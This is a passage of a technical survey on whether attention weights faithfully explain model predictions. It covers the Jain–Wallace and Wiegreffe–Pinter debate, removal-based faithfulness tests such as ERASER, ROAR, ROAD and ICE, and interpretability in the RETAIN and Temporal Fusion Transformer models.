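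In many models, the decision flipped only after most of the weights were removed, even when attention covered hundreds of words. It flipped much sooner in word-level models whose encoder combined each word only with its two neighbors on either side, and sooner still in models with no encoder. In those, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words over many vectors.

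### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation experiment convincing but rejected the argument based on altered weights for two reasons.

One objection to these tests is that the model did not learn the substituted weights. A component of the model normally computes the weights, and its parameters are trained together with those of the encoder and the output layer. People read attention as an explanation because the model learned to attend to those words, so replacing the weights removes the basis for that reading. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights separately for each text, so they never showed that a single trained model could produce all of them. The objection has less force against Serrano and Smith, who altered the weights in the same way for every ranking they compared.

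The other reason is that attention can offer "an explanation; not the explanation". A yes-or-no classifier reduces an average IMDB review to one number by combining 179 weighted vectors, so many sets of weights give the same number. Finding one of them is unsurprising, particularly when the search starts over for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling had much more effect on the CNN questions, where the output is more open-ended. In the question-answering examples, the weights found by the search often fell on another occurrence of the correct word.

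Even if different weights can produce the same output, the original weights are still a true record of the weighted sum that the model computed. But people usually read a darkly shaded word as the reason for the label, and the weights don't support that reading without the output scores.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. They used recurrent classifiers and six of Jain and Wallace's datasets, all with two classes.

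### Equal weights and random seeds

The first experiment was to train models that give every word equal weight. If a task needs attention, these models should do clearly worse than models that learn their weights. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
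| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Attention hardly helps on the two news datasets, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both from their later tests, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST as a borderline case. 20 Newsgroups had also produced the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's experiment, so some of the most striking evidence against attention comes from a task where attention hardly helps.

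However, this result shows only that a different model can perform about as well without learned weights. A model trained with attention may still rely on it. A user who sees an attention map from a news classifier cannot tell from the map that equal weights would have worked about as well, but developers can check this before they decide to display it.

Next, they trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, to see how much attention weights vary without any manipulation. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, but varied a lot from seed to seed for texts without a diabetes diagnosis. Jain and Wallace's search had found very different weights for exactly these texts, and this variation makes that finding less impressive. It is also a reason not to treat one model's attention map as a fact about the data.

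### Guiding a simpler network

In their third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from a trained recurrent model and gave them to a much simpler network. Like Jain and Wallace's "average" encoder, this network processes each word separately, but it must average the results using the supplied weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained and tested it with several kinds of weights. If the original weights pick out informative words, they should help the simpler network classify text.

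| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial recurrent model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's weights worked better than both equal weights and weights that the simple network learned itself. On Diabetes, they raised the F1 score to 0.753, while weights from an adversarial model, described below, gave only 0.503. On Anemia, the adversarial weights did as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive cases and to a few telltale words in them, which kept the adversarial weights closer to the originals.

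This is good evidence that trained attention weights are not arbitrary, because they highlight words that help predict the label. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the recurrent model may have based its prediction on something else, even though the highlighted words are useful to the simple network.

The poor results of the adversarial weights are similarly ambiguous. If the adversarial model's encoder mixes evidence between words, the weights could accurately describe how the model uses its vectors and still work poorly in a network that processes each word separately.

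### Training an adversary end to end

The last test answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's own objection to pasted-in weights. They trained a complete second model to imitate the original model's predictions while keeping its attention weights far from the original ones. For each text, training minimizes

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversarial model, b is the original and λ sets how strongly training pushes the weights apart. One set of parameters has to work for every text. The table shows the adversaries with the best F1 scores among those with an average divergence above 0.4.

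| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversary | Mean change in output (TVD) | Mean divergence of weights (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Two models can therefore make nearly the same predictions with very different attention maps, though how far the maps can diverge depends on the data. On IMDB, a larger λ raised the average divergence to 0.615, close to the maximum, and the F1 score was still 0.905. On Diabetes, the F1 score fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, below the score of the model with equal weights.

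Trained adversaries produced less extreme weights than Jain and Wallace's search did. For the review phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary gave several words weights above 0.1. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the search greatly exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated, but that most of their own results still lend some support to the claim that it can be manipulated.

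### Which claims survive

Both sides accept the low correlations. The finding that very different weights can accompany the same prediction also stands, and the trained adversaries support it more strongly than the original search did. It does not hold equally for all data. In both papers, the weights for positive diabetes cases were hard to change without changing the prediction.

It is less certain that "attention is not explanation" follows from this. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that it depends on what people want from an explanation. If a plausible account is enough, the existence of other accounts is not a problem. But they agree that the adversarial results should concern anyone who wants the one faithful account of how the model links input to output. For the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg gave, the defense based on plausibility is little use to a user who needs to know what produced the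 label.

The adversarial models also matter to anyone who inspects a system built by someone else. A model can predict well and still display misleading attention weights, and Pruthi and colleagues (2020) showed that developers can train models to display such weights.

### Guiding a translation model

Jain and Wallace left translation out of their tests. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, use an idea similar to the guided network in transformers that translate into English. They take importance scores linking source and target words from a trained "teacher" model and build them into the attention of an untrained "student". They then compare the student's BLEU score with that of a student trained without the importance scores.

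The eight importance measures tested include attention averaged over all layers and heads, and Value Zeroing, which sets one word's value vector to zero inside the attention layers and measures how much the resulting representations change. The table shows the BLEU scores when the student multiplies its own raw attention scores by the teacher's importance scores. This was generally the most effective of four ways to combine the two.

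| Teacher and source language | No scores | Attention | Value Zeroing | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian-MT, German | 25.8 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 35.4 |
| Marian-MT, French | 27.0 | 55.8 | 54.1 | 40.1 |
| Marian-MT, Arabic | 40.7 | 66.4 | 68.7 | 54.2 |
| mBART, German | 26.1 | 39.0 | 51.4 | 28.8 |
| mBART, French | 27.1 | 59.7 | 63.0 | 37.5 |
| mBART, Arabic | 40.7 | 73.4 | 74.4 | 53.5 |

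Attention was among the most helpful measures for both teachers. Random scores and scores concentrated near the diagonal made the student worse, so the gains depend on what the scores contain. But attention from mBART, the larger teacher, lowered the German results under the other three ways of combining scores. Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute the drop to mBART's tendency to give the last source word a high weight regardless of the target word.

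They also trained students to reproduce the teacher's own translations instead of human ones, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. For German with Marian-MT, attention raised the BLEU score from 54.6 to 75.4, while integrated gradients raised it to 67.3.

The teacher computes the importance scores from the finished translation, and the student receives them at test time. The scores can therefore leak information about the answer, so these numbers do not measure ordinary translation quality. The scores helped mainly in the student's encoder, which processes only the source sentence. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues put them into the layers that link source and target, the scores usually made the results worse.

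Attention may have a built-in advantage here as well. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a separate transformer to reproduce each measure's scores. The better it recovered a measure's top three source words, the more that measure tended to help students, with correlations of roughly 0.88 to 0.97 for Marian-MT. Attention-like scores may be easier for an attention-based student to use, whether or not they are the most faithful account of the teacher.

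## Removal tests: how they are scored and why they disagree

Removal tests delete or mask part of the input and rerun the whole model, which also recomputes the attention weights. They need only the model's output, so they can score any importance measure. Most automatic tests of faithfulness are removal tests.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard scores for text come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support the correct label. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the full text x, and let r be the words that an explanation highlights. The class stays fixed throughout.

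comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the highlighted words lowers the model's confidence in its prediction. It has low sufficiency, because keeping only those words lowers that confidence very little.

The classifier from earlier sections labels "Film wastes talent" negative with a probability of 0.62. If the encoder does not mix information between words, highlighting one word at a time gives these scores:

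| Highlighted word | Attention weight | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.6 | −0.18 | 0.15 |
| wastes | 0.3 | 0.16 | −0.26 |
| talent | 0.1 | −0.03 | 0.24 |

Both scores rank "wastes" above "Film", although "Film" gets more attention. For a single word, comprehensiveness is the leave-one-out score with its sign kept. Here the sign shows that the classifier becomes more confident when "Film" is removed.

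Attention gives every word a weight, so the researcher must decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues either set this number to the average length of the passages people marked, or average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. The table shows the averaged scores for a transformer with a recurrent layer and an attention layer on top.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: attention | Gradients | LIME | Random | Sufficiency: attention | Random |
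|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.330 |
| FEVER fact-checking | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC questions | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E questions | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.217 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI sentence pairs | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.487 |

Attention clearly beat random scores on the movie reviews. On FEVER and CoS-E it was barely better than random, and on e-SNLI its sufficiency was worse than random. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on every dataset, but it has an advantage on this test because it also works by removing words.

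### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers who work with images usually plot the whole course of the removal. For a deletion curve, they remove elements from the most important down and record the probability of the predicted class at each step. For an insertion curve, they start from a blank or blurred input and restore the elements in the same order. If Sᵢ stands for the i highest-ranked of d elements, the areas under the two curves are

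deletion area = (1/d) Σᵢ p(x without Sᵢ)

insertion area = (1/d) Σᵢ p(Sᵢ alone)

A good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. Subtracting the deletion area from p(x) gives the average comprehensiveness over all sizes, and subtracting the insertion area gives the average sufficiency. In the headline, restoring words in order of attention gives probabilities of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.62, an area of 0.58. Restoring them in order of contribution size starts with "wastes" and gives an area of 0.72. Patch flipping, a test for tissue slides, works the same way.

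### Inputs with holes

A classifier trained only on whole reviews may change its output when half the words are removed, either because it has lost evidence or just because the input is unlike its training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the useful information, so the original classifier failed largely because it had not learned to handle such images.

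Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain the problem differently. They argue that when a test replaces part of a finished model's input, the replacement is clearly what changes the output. The problem is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but other things also shape the model's output on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a transformer learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and a test replaces each word with a special mask symbol that never appeared in the training data. Every score then depends on the model's output for that symbol, and the random starting weights and the training settings largely determine that output.

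### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Score every pixel of every training and test image with the importance measure.
2. Replace the highest-scored 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average color.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the damaged training images and record its accuracy on the damaged test images.
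4. Repeat the training five times, and compare the result with random removal.

Accuracy should fall faster when the importance measure is better. With retraining, plain gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random removal at every level of removal on all three image datasets, although both had looked effective without retraining. Two methods that combine the gradients of 15 noisy copies of each image clearly did best.

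An experiment with artificial data supports retraining. Only 4 of the 16 inputs carried information, and Hooker and colleagues tested a ranking that put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as though the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until only the four informative inputs remained.

But retraining produces a different model from the one the explanation describes, and the new model can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. If several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

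The holes left by removal can also reveal the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task where the label depends on whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so removal leaves a hole on that side. The retrained model can infer the label from the hole's position, and the good explanation gets a bad score. This also happens with real data. Using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the shapes of the holes, without pixel values. With the holes produced by one importance measure, the network's accuracy was almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

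### Filling the holes

Rong and colleagues therefore made the holes harder to detect. Their method, ROAD, fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors plus a little noise. Each direct neighbor has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbor has a weight of 1/12.

The new filling made the results more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight importance measures twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed fill color and retraining, and 0.61 with the new filling. Retraining also no longer changed the rankings much, so they dropped it, which cut the computing time by about 99%.

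Another weakness of ROAR and ROAD is that an importance map's score can improve without the map gaining any information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred importance maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

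The likely reason is that blurring a map makes the test remove compact areas instead of scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, a retrained model's accuracy was 71% when a random half of the pixels were removed, but 28% when a random rectangle of the same size was removed. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two top-scoring methods seemed to remove whole objects, so the shape of the removed areas may explain part of those methods' success.

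For text, Hase and colleagues compared five ways to take out a word:

- deleting it
- replacing its vector with zeros
- replacing it with a mask symbol
- averaging the prediction over possible substitutes
- blocking attention to it

Some of these produced less unfamiliar inputs than others, but changing how the model was trained helped much more. For each training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. The models became far more robust to missing words and lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average across six datasets. Only someone who can train the model can use this method, and the resulting scores describe the retrained model, which may use the text differently from the original.

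### Comparison with random explanations

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and puts random explanations through the same damage. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built a benchmark on this idea. For each text, they keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and compute how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (p(r alone) − p(empty input)) / (p(x) − p(empty input))

A sufficiency test keeps only the words that the explanation highlights. In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain and 0.50 for an empty input, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. Retention is also calculated for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets with lower retention than the explanation, and chance would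 give 50%.

The tests covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, on 500 texts from each of four English datasets. One explanation averaged attention over all layers and heads, and the other used gradients. The table gives the win rates when all the other tokens were deleted.

| Dataset | Attention, mean (range) | Gradients, mean (range) | Models where attention was ahead |
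|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film review sentences | 57% (45–68) | 47% (41–56) | 7 of 7 |
| IMDB film reviews | 69% (44–95) | 65% (43–91) | 6 of 7 |
| e-SNLI sentence pairs | 73% (64–86) | 59% (30–97) | 6 of 7 |
| AG News | 56% (48–71) | 49% (39–61) | 6 of 7 |

Attention did better than gradients here. It also beat gradients on sufficiency in ERASER, on four of the five datasets listed earlier (all except e-SNLI). Gradients were ahead only on comprehensiveness. However, 18 of ICE's 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation had win rates below 50%, meaning the highlighted words preserved the prediction less well than random ones. Four of the 18 used attention maps and 14 used gradient maps. Most of these win rates were close to 50%, and only two were below 40%.

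Basu and Chakraborty also replaced the other tokens with passages from other texts in the same dataset, after filtering out words that indicate a label. This can reverse the ranking of attention and gradients. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention's score fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while gradients stayed at about 83%. For Qwen 2.5 on the same data, attention scored about 77% with either replacement method. The median gap between the two replacement methods on the three short-text datasets was 1.7 points, so the Llama result is an extreme case. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both scores and relying on the result where they agree.

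The result also depends on the prompt and the share of tokens kept. On SST-2, attention beat gradients by 10.7 points with GPT-2's standard prompt but lost by 11.8 points with a shorter one. For GPT-2 on German reviews, gradients were ahead when 10% of the tokens remained (54.5% to 47.2%), but attention was ahead when 50% remained (66.6% to 42.0%). Some newer tests for language models correct for the number of words kept.

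Basu and Chakraborty found almost no relation between the win rate and plausibility. For three models on e-SNLI, they correlated the win rate with the overlap between the highlighted words and the words people had marked, and every correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value. This covers only one dataset, but it fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that human agreement cannot substitute for faithfulness.

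Beating random words is a weak test, since many words in a text carry little evidence for any label. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair, because a random set of the same size usually consists of scattered words, while an attention map may keep a readable phrase. Song and colleagues' rectangles show how much this kind of difference can matter for images.

### When the criteria themselves conflict

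Even a perfect way of removing elements would not make the criteria agree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* shows this with a model that has four input features and gives the full input a score of 20. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. With only two features left, the scores are:

- 1 for features 1 and 2
- 7 for features 2 and 3
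- 6 for features 3 and 4
- 5 for features 1 and 4

The example adds a third criterion, infidelity. An explanation's importance scores predict how much the output will change when the input changes, and infidelity is the average squared error of those predictions. Here, the input changes are the four single-feature removals. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's top two features.

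| Explanation | Importance of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best by one criterion. A exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but keeping only its top two features gives a score of just 1. Keeping only B's top two preserves the most of the score. Removing C's top two lowers the score the most, because only features 1 and 2 remain. Sufficiency therefore ranks B above C, while comprehensiveness reverses that order. The criteria disagree because each feature's effect depends on which others are present, not because any of the three numbers was measured wrongly.

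According to the paper, removal tests disagree because an explanation does not specify what it claims. Highlighting words could mean that the prediction depends on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. Which meaning to test has to depend on how the explanation will be used. The paper's case study is the notice that US lenders must send when they turn down a loan applicant. The rules require the notice to give the principal reasons accurately but do not prescribe one method for selecting them, so they settle only some of these choices.

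### Two pitfalls in a breast MRI study

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven kinds of importance map on a transformer that sorts breast scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The transformer's accuracy was only 57%, and the test set had 116 scans, so the rankings may not carry over to other models, but the problems with the tests are more general.

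The result of a removal test can depend on how patches of the image are removed. When Poolpol and colleagues painted patches black, the deletion area was 0.355 for random removal and 0.347 for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. The blackened images were so unlike real scans that it hardly mattered which patches were missing. When the researchers instead blocked the transformer's attention to the patches, the areas differed clearly, at 0.512 for random removal and 0.336 for Grad-CAM.

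The other problem was comparing Grad-CAM, which produces a separate map for each class, with attention, which produces the same map for all classes. Attention from the last layer had a deletion area of 0.407, which looks much worse than Grad-CAM's 0.336. But when Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, the area rose to 0.475. The best of the averaged gradient-based methods scored 0.403, about the same as attention. Attention's disadvantage therefore seems to come largely from lacking information about the class.

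### Explanations built to pass the test

If a removal score measures faithfulness, it makes sense to search for the explanation with the best score. Hase and colleagues did this for text. They found that LIME and integrated gradients, given the same computing budget, did not consistently beat a search through random selections of words. Only a more systematic search that they designed for the purpose did.

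Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a second network to produce the best possible pixel rankings for an image classifier. At each training step, the network ranks the pixels, keeps a random number of the highest-ranked ones, and blanks the rest, blurs them or replaces them with noise. Training rewards rankings that keep the classifier confident in its original label. The network's insertion area minus deletion area averaged 0.494 across four image classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE, an established method that masks random regions. RISE scored 0.139 higher on one of the four.

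This is strong evidence that the network is good at finding pixels that preserve the output. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness more broadly, because training and evaluation used the same kinds of replacement. The score also depended on the replacement. For one classifier it was 0.466 with blank pixels and 0.261 with blurred ones, although the order of the three methods compared did not change. To check that the maps depend on the classifier, Møller and colleagues randomized its weights, and the new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones.

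A single ranking of pixels can be the best at every size only if each best set contains all the smaller best sets. For example, the best ten pixels must include the best nine. Møller and colleagues concede that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many models. When it doesn't hold, no heatmap can be right for every number of pixels.

### What a removal score licenses

A removal score supports a claim about one model's outputs under a stated removal method, number of elements and baseline. For example, when Basu and Chakraborty kept only the 20% most attended tokens in IMDB reviews, Qwen 2.5 preserved its predictions better than it did with about 95% of random selections. A developer could cite that result to argue that selecting tokens by attention gives this model a useful extract of a review.

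A good score on a removal test would not justify telling a user that each shaded word is a reason for the label. The test scores the words as a set, and some of them may do nothing or count against the prediction. The score also does not show how the model arrived at its output. Basu and Chakraborty describe their measure as behavioral and say that a claim about the mechanism would require examining the model's internal representations.

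A correct map can also score low on comprehensiveness. If a review makes the same complaint in five sentences, deleting the most attended one may not change the prediction even if the model relied on it, because the other four still support the label. A developer can check for this by deleting all five together.

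## Health records and time series: RETAIN and later sequence models

Recurrent text classifiers mix information between words before weighting them, and their attention maps show each word's weight but not the other factor in its contribution. Three years before Jain and Wallace's paper, *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) described a model for health records that avoids both problems. The model computes a vector for each doctor's visit from that visit alone, and it reports contributions as well as weights. The contributions add up exactly to the model's score, but they still don't fully show how it reaches a prediction.

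### How RETAIN computes a prediction

A health record is a sequence of visits, each with a set of codes for diagnoses, medications and procedures. Let xⱼ be a list with one entry for every possible code, equal to 1 if visit j includes that code and 0 if it does not. RETAIN works in five steps:

1. Multiply xⱼ by a learned matrix to get a vector for the visit, vⱼ = W_emb xⱼ. The matrix has one column per code, so vⱼ is the sum of the columns for the codes in that visit.
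2. Run a recurrent network over the visit vectors from the latest to the earliest. Turn its state at each visit into a raw score, and apply the softmax to get one attention weight αⱼ per visit.
3. Run a second recurrent network in the same direction. Turn its state at each visit into a vector βⱼ whose entries lie between −1 and 1.
4. Multiply βⱼ and vⱼ entry by entry, which the symbol ⊙ denotes, and compute the weighted sum c = Σⱼ αⱼ(βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ).
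5. Compute the score Wc + b with learned parameters W and b, and convert it into a probability.

RETAIN is short for "reverse time attention". Choi and colleagues compare the backward order to a doctor who starts from the present and works back through the record. The backward order also has a practical advantage, because a network that started from the oldest visit would always give that visit the same raw score and the same β, whatever happened to the patient later.

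Unlike a typical recurrent text classifier, which has a complicated encoder and a simple scoring function, RETAIN has a simple encoder and uses recurrent networks for the scoring. Information about the order of visits therefore enters only through the attention weights α and β.

### The contribution of one code

Each visit vector is a sum over codes, so the score is too. Writing W_emb[:,k] for the column that belongs to code k, and substituting steps 1 and 4 into step 5, gives

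Wc + b = b + Σⱼ Σₖ αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ W_emb[:,k]) xⱼₖ

The contribution of code k at visit j is therefore

ωⱼₖ = αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ W_emb[:,k]) xⱼₖ

Like a word's contribution in the headline example, this is an attention weight multiplied by an output score. But here a code's output score can change from visit to visit because β does.

Suppose W = (1.5, 1.0) and the column for one diagnosis is (1.0, 0.5). The patient received this diagnosis at two visits, and the other visits share the remaining attention weight of 0.2.

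| Visit | α | β | β ⊙ column | Output score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | 0.5 | (0.8, −0.2) | (0.8, −0.1) | 1.1 | +0.55 |
| Earlier | 0.3 | (−0.6, 0.4) | (−0.6, 0.2) | −0.7 | −0.21 |

The same diagnosis raises the predicted risk at one visit and lowers it at the other. A map of the α values would show only that the recent visit has more weight. Without β, the diagnosis would have an output score of 2.0 at both visits, and its contribution could never change sign.

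Adding contributions together can hide this kind of reversal. *RetainVis* (2018) describes an interactive tool built on an extended version of the model. The tool scores each visit by summing the contributions of its codes, and summarizes each code's contribution for a patient by summing over all visits. In the summary, this diagnosis would appear as a single contribution of +0.34.

### What the exact sum leaves out

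The formula treats α and β as fixed numbers, although RETAIN computes both from the codes. Choi and colleagues did this on purpose, and Jain and Wallace later did the same when they computed gradient importance. The contributions therefore show how the model used each code given the weights, but not which codes produced those weights.

Removing a code from a visit can change β at that visit and at every earlier one, because the second network reads the visits in reverse order. It can also change α at every visit, because the weights must sum to one. Suppose removing the recent diagnosis changed β at the earlier visit from (−0.6, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.4) and left everything else the same. The earlier visit's contribution would then be 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.2) = +0.15. The two contributions originally summed to 0.34, so the score would fall by only 0.19, although the formula gives the recent diagnosis a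 contribution of 0.55.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. A doctor who wants to know how much lower the risk score would be without this diagnosis needs the leave-one-out figure, not the contribution of +0.55. Computing the leave-one-out figure requires running the model again.

### The heart failure study

Choi and colleagues used records from Sutter Health, a US health system, covering 263,683 patients and about 14.4 million visits. They grouped the medical codes in these records into 615 categories. The task was to predict a heart failure diagnosis from the preceding 18 months of visits, using 3,884 patients who received the diagnosis and 28,903 similar patients who did not.

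The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with heart failure higher than a randomly chosen patient without it.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on code counts | 0.7900 |
| Feed-forward network on code counts | 0.8256 |
| Recurrent network without attention | 0.8706 |
| Recurrent encoder with simple attention | 0.8624 |
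| Recurrent encoder with reverse-time attention | 0.8717 |
| RETAIN | 0.8705 |

The standard errors are about 0.008, so the four models that use the order of visits are practically tied. RETAIN's simple encoder did not measurably reduce accuracy on this task. RETAIN's lead over logistic regression overstates its advantage over interpretable models in general, because the logistic regression received only the total count of each code and had no information about timing.

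The evidence for interpretability was much weaker. Choi and colleagues examined the record of one patient, who had skin problems for some time, then heart rhythm, valve and artery disease, and finally heart failure. The skin codes contributed little to the model's prediction and the recent heart codes contributed a lot, as a doctor would expect. This agreement makes the explanation plausible but does not test whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

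In one of two edits to this patient's record, they reversed the order of the visits, which lowered the predicted risk from 24.7% to 9.0%. A logistic regression on code counts would predict the same risk for either order. Reversing the order doesn't change any visit vector, so the entire fall came from changes in α and β, which the contribution formula holds fixed.

The other edit added two drugs for heart rhythm problems to the later visits, which lowered the predicted risk to 21.7%. The drugs had negative contributions, and adding them also reduced the positive contributions of valve disease and rhythm problems at the last visit. The chart attributes those reductions to the diagnoses, but they are part of the drugs' effect on the score. Choi and colleagues suggest that the lower risk shows the benefit of proper medication. However, a model trained on past records can only show that the drugs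 are associated with lower risk in those records, given the other codes.

### Later tests of RETAIN

*What went wrong and when?* (2020) introduced FIT, an importance measure for time series, and compared it with seven others, including RETAIN's scores. One test used artificial data with three series, where the label changes to 1 as soon as a spike appears in the first series. Spikes in the other two don't affect the label. A good measure should give its highest score to the first series at the moment of the spike.

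RETAIN's scores had an AUC of 0.249 for picking out the right series and moment, where random scores would get 0.5. The seven other methods all reached at least 0.926. Those methods can explain any trained network, but RETAIN's scores describe only RETAIN, so its poor result could mean either that its weights were misleading or that it had not learned the rule.

In a harder artificial dataset, the label depends on one series in one hidden state and on a different series in the other state. RETAIN scored 0.510, no better than chance, but six of the eight measures scored below 0.56. Only FIT did clearly better, at 0.798. The test counts a measurement as important only at the moment the state changes, and FIT measures changes in the prediction at each moment. Attention and gradients often marked the right series, but continued to mark it for as long as the state lasted. A user might reasonably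 accept that answer, since the label depends on that series throughout.

The same paper reports removal tests on intensive care records, with death in the next 48 hours as the outcome. For patients whose predicted risk had changed sharply, the test replaced the 50 highest-scored measurements with the previous values of the same variables. This lowered the AUC by 0.032 with RETAIN's ranking and by 0.056 to 0.133 with the other methods' rankings. RETAIN also came last when the test removed only measurements above the 95th percentile of scores, though its results varied enough between runs to overlap with those of several other methods.

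Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, applied 14 importance measures to a harder case, a model that updates its prediction of circulatory failure every five minutes. Gradient-based maps often changed a lot from one prediction to the next, although a patient's condition rarely changes that fast. RETAIN's scores were smooth over time but covered a narrow range. After the failure began, they marked nearly all of the 231 clinical features as important, which gives a doctor little to act on. Yadav and Subbian inspected only two patients' maps and judged them by how sensible they looked.

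RETAIN's contribution formula improves on an attention map because it includes the sign and the second factor, but these tests give little reason to trust its scores to show which measurements a prediction depends on.

### Variable weights in the Temporal Fusion Transformer

The Temporal Fusion Transformer makes forecasts several steps ahead, for example daily sales for the next 30 days. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) describes two sets of weights that users can inspect, one for variables, such as past sales or holidays, and one for time steps.

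For the variables, the model first turns each variable j at time t into a vector. A small network takes all these vectors together and outputs one weight per variable, vₜⱼ, through a softmax. Each variable's vector also passes through a network of its own, which produces a processed vector zₜⱼ. The model then computes the weighted sum

zₜ = Σⱼ vₜⱼ zₜⱼ

Each processed vector contains information from only its own variable, so each weight belongs to the variable named in the display. The design resembles RETAIN's in this respect, but the weight is still only one factor in a variable's contribution.

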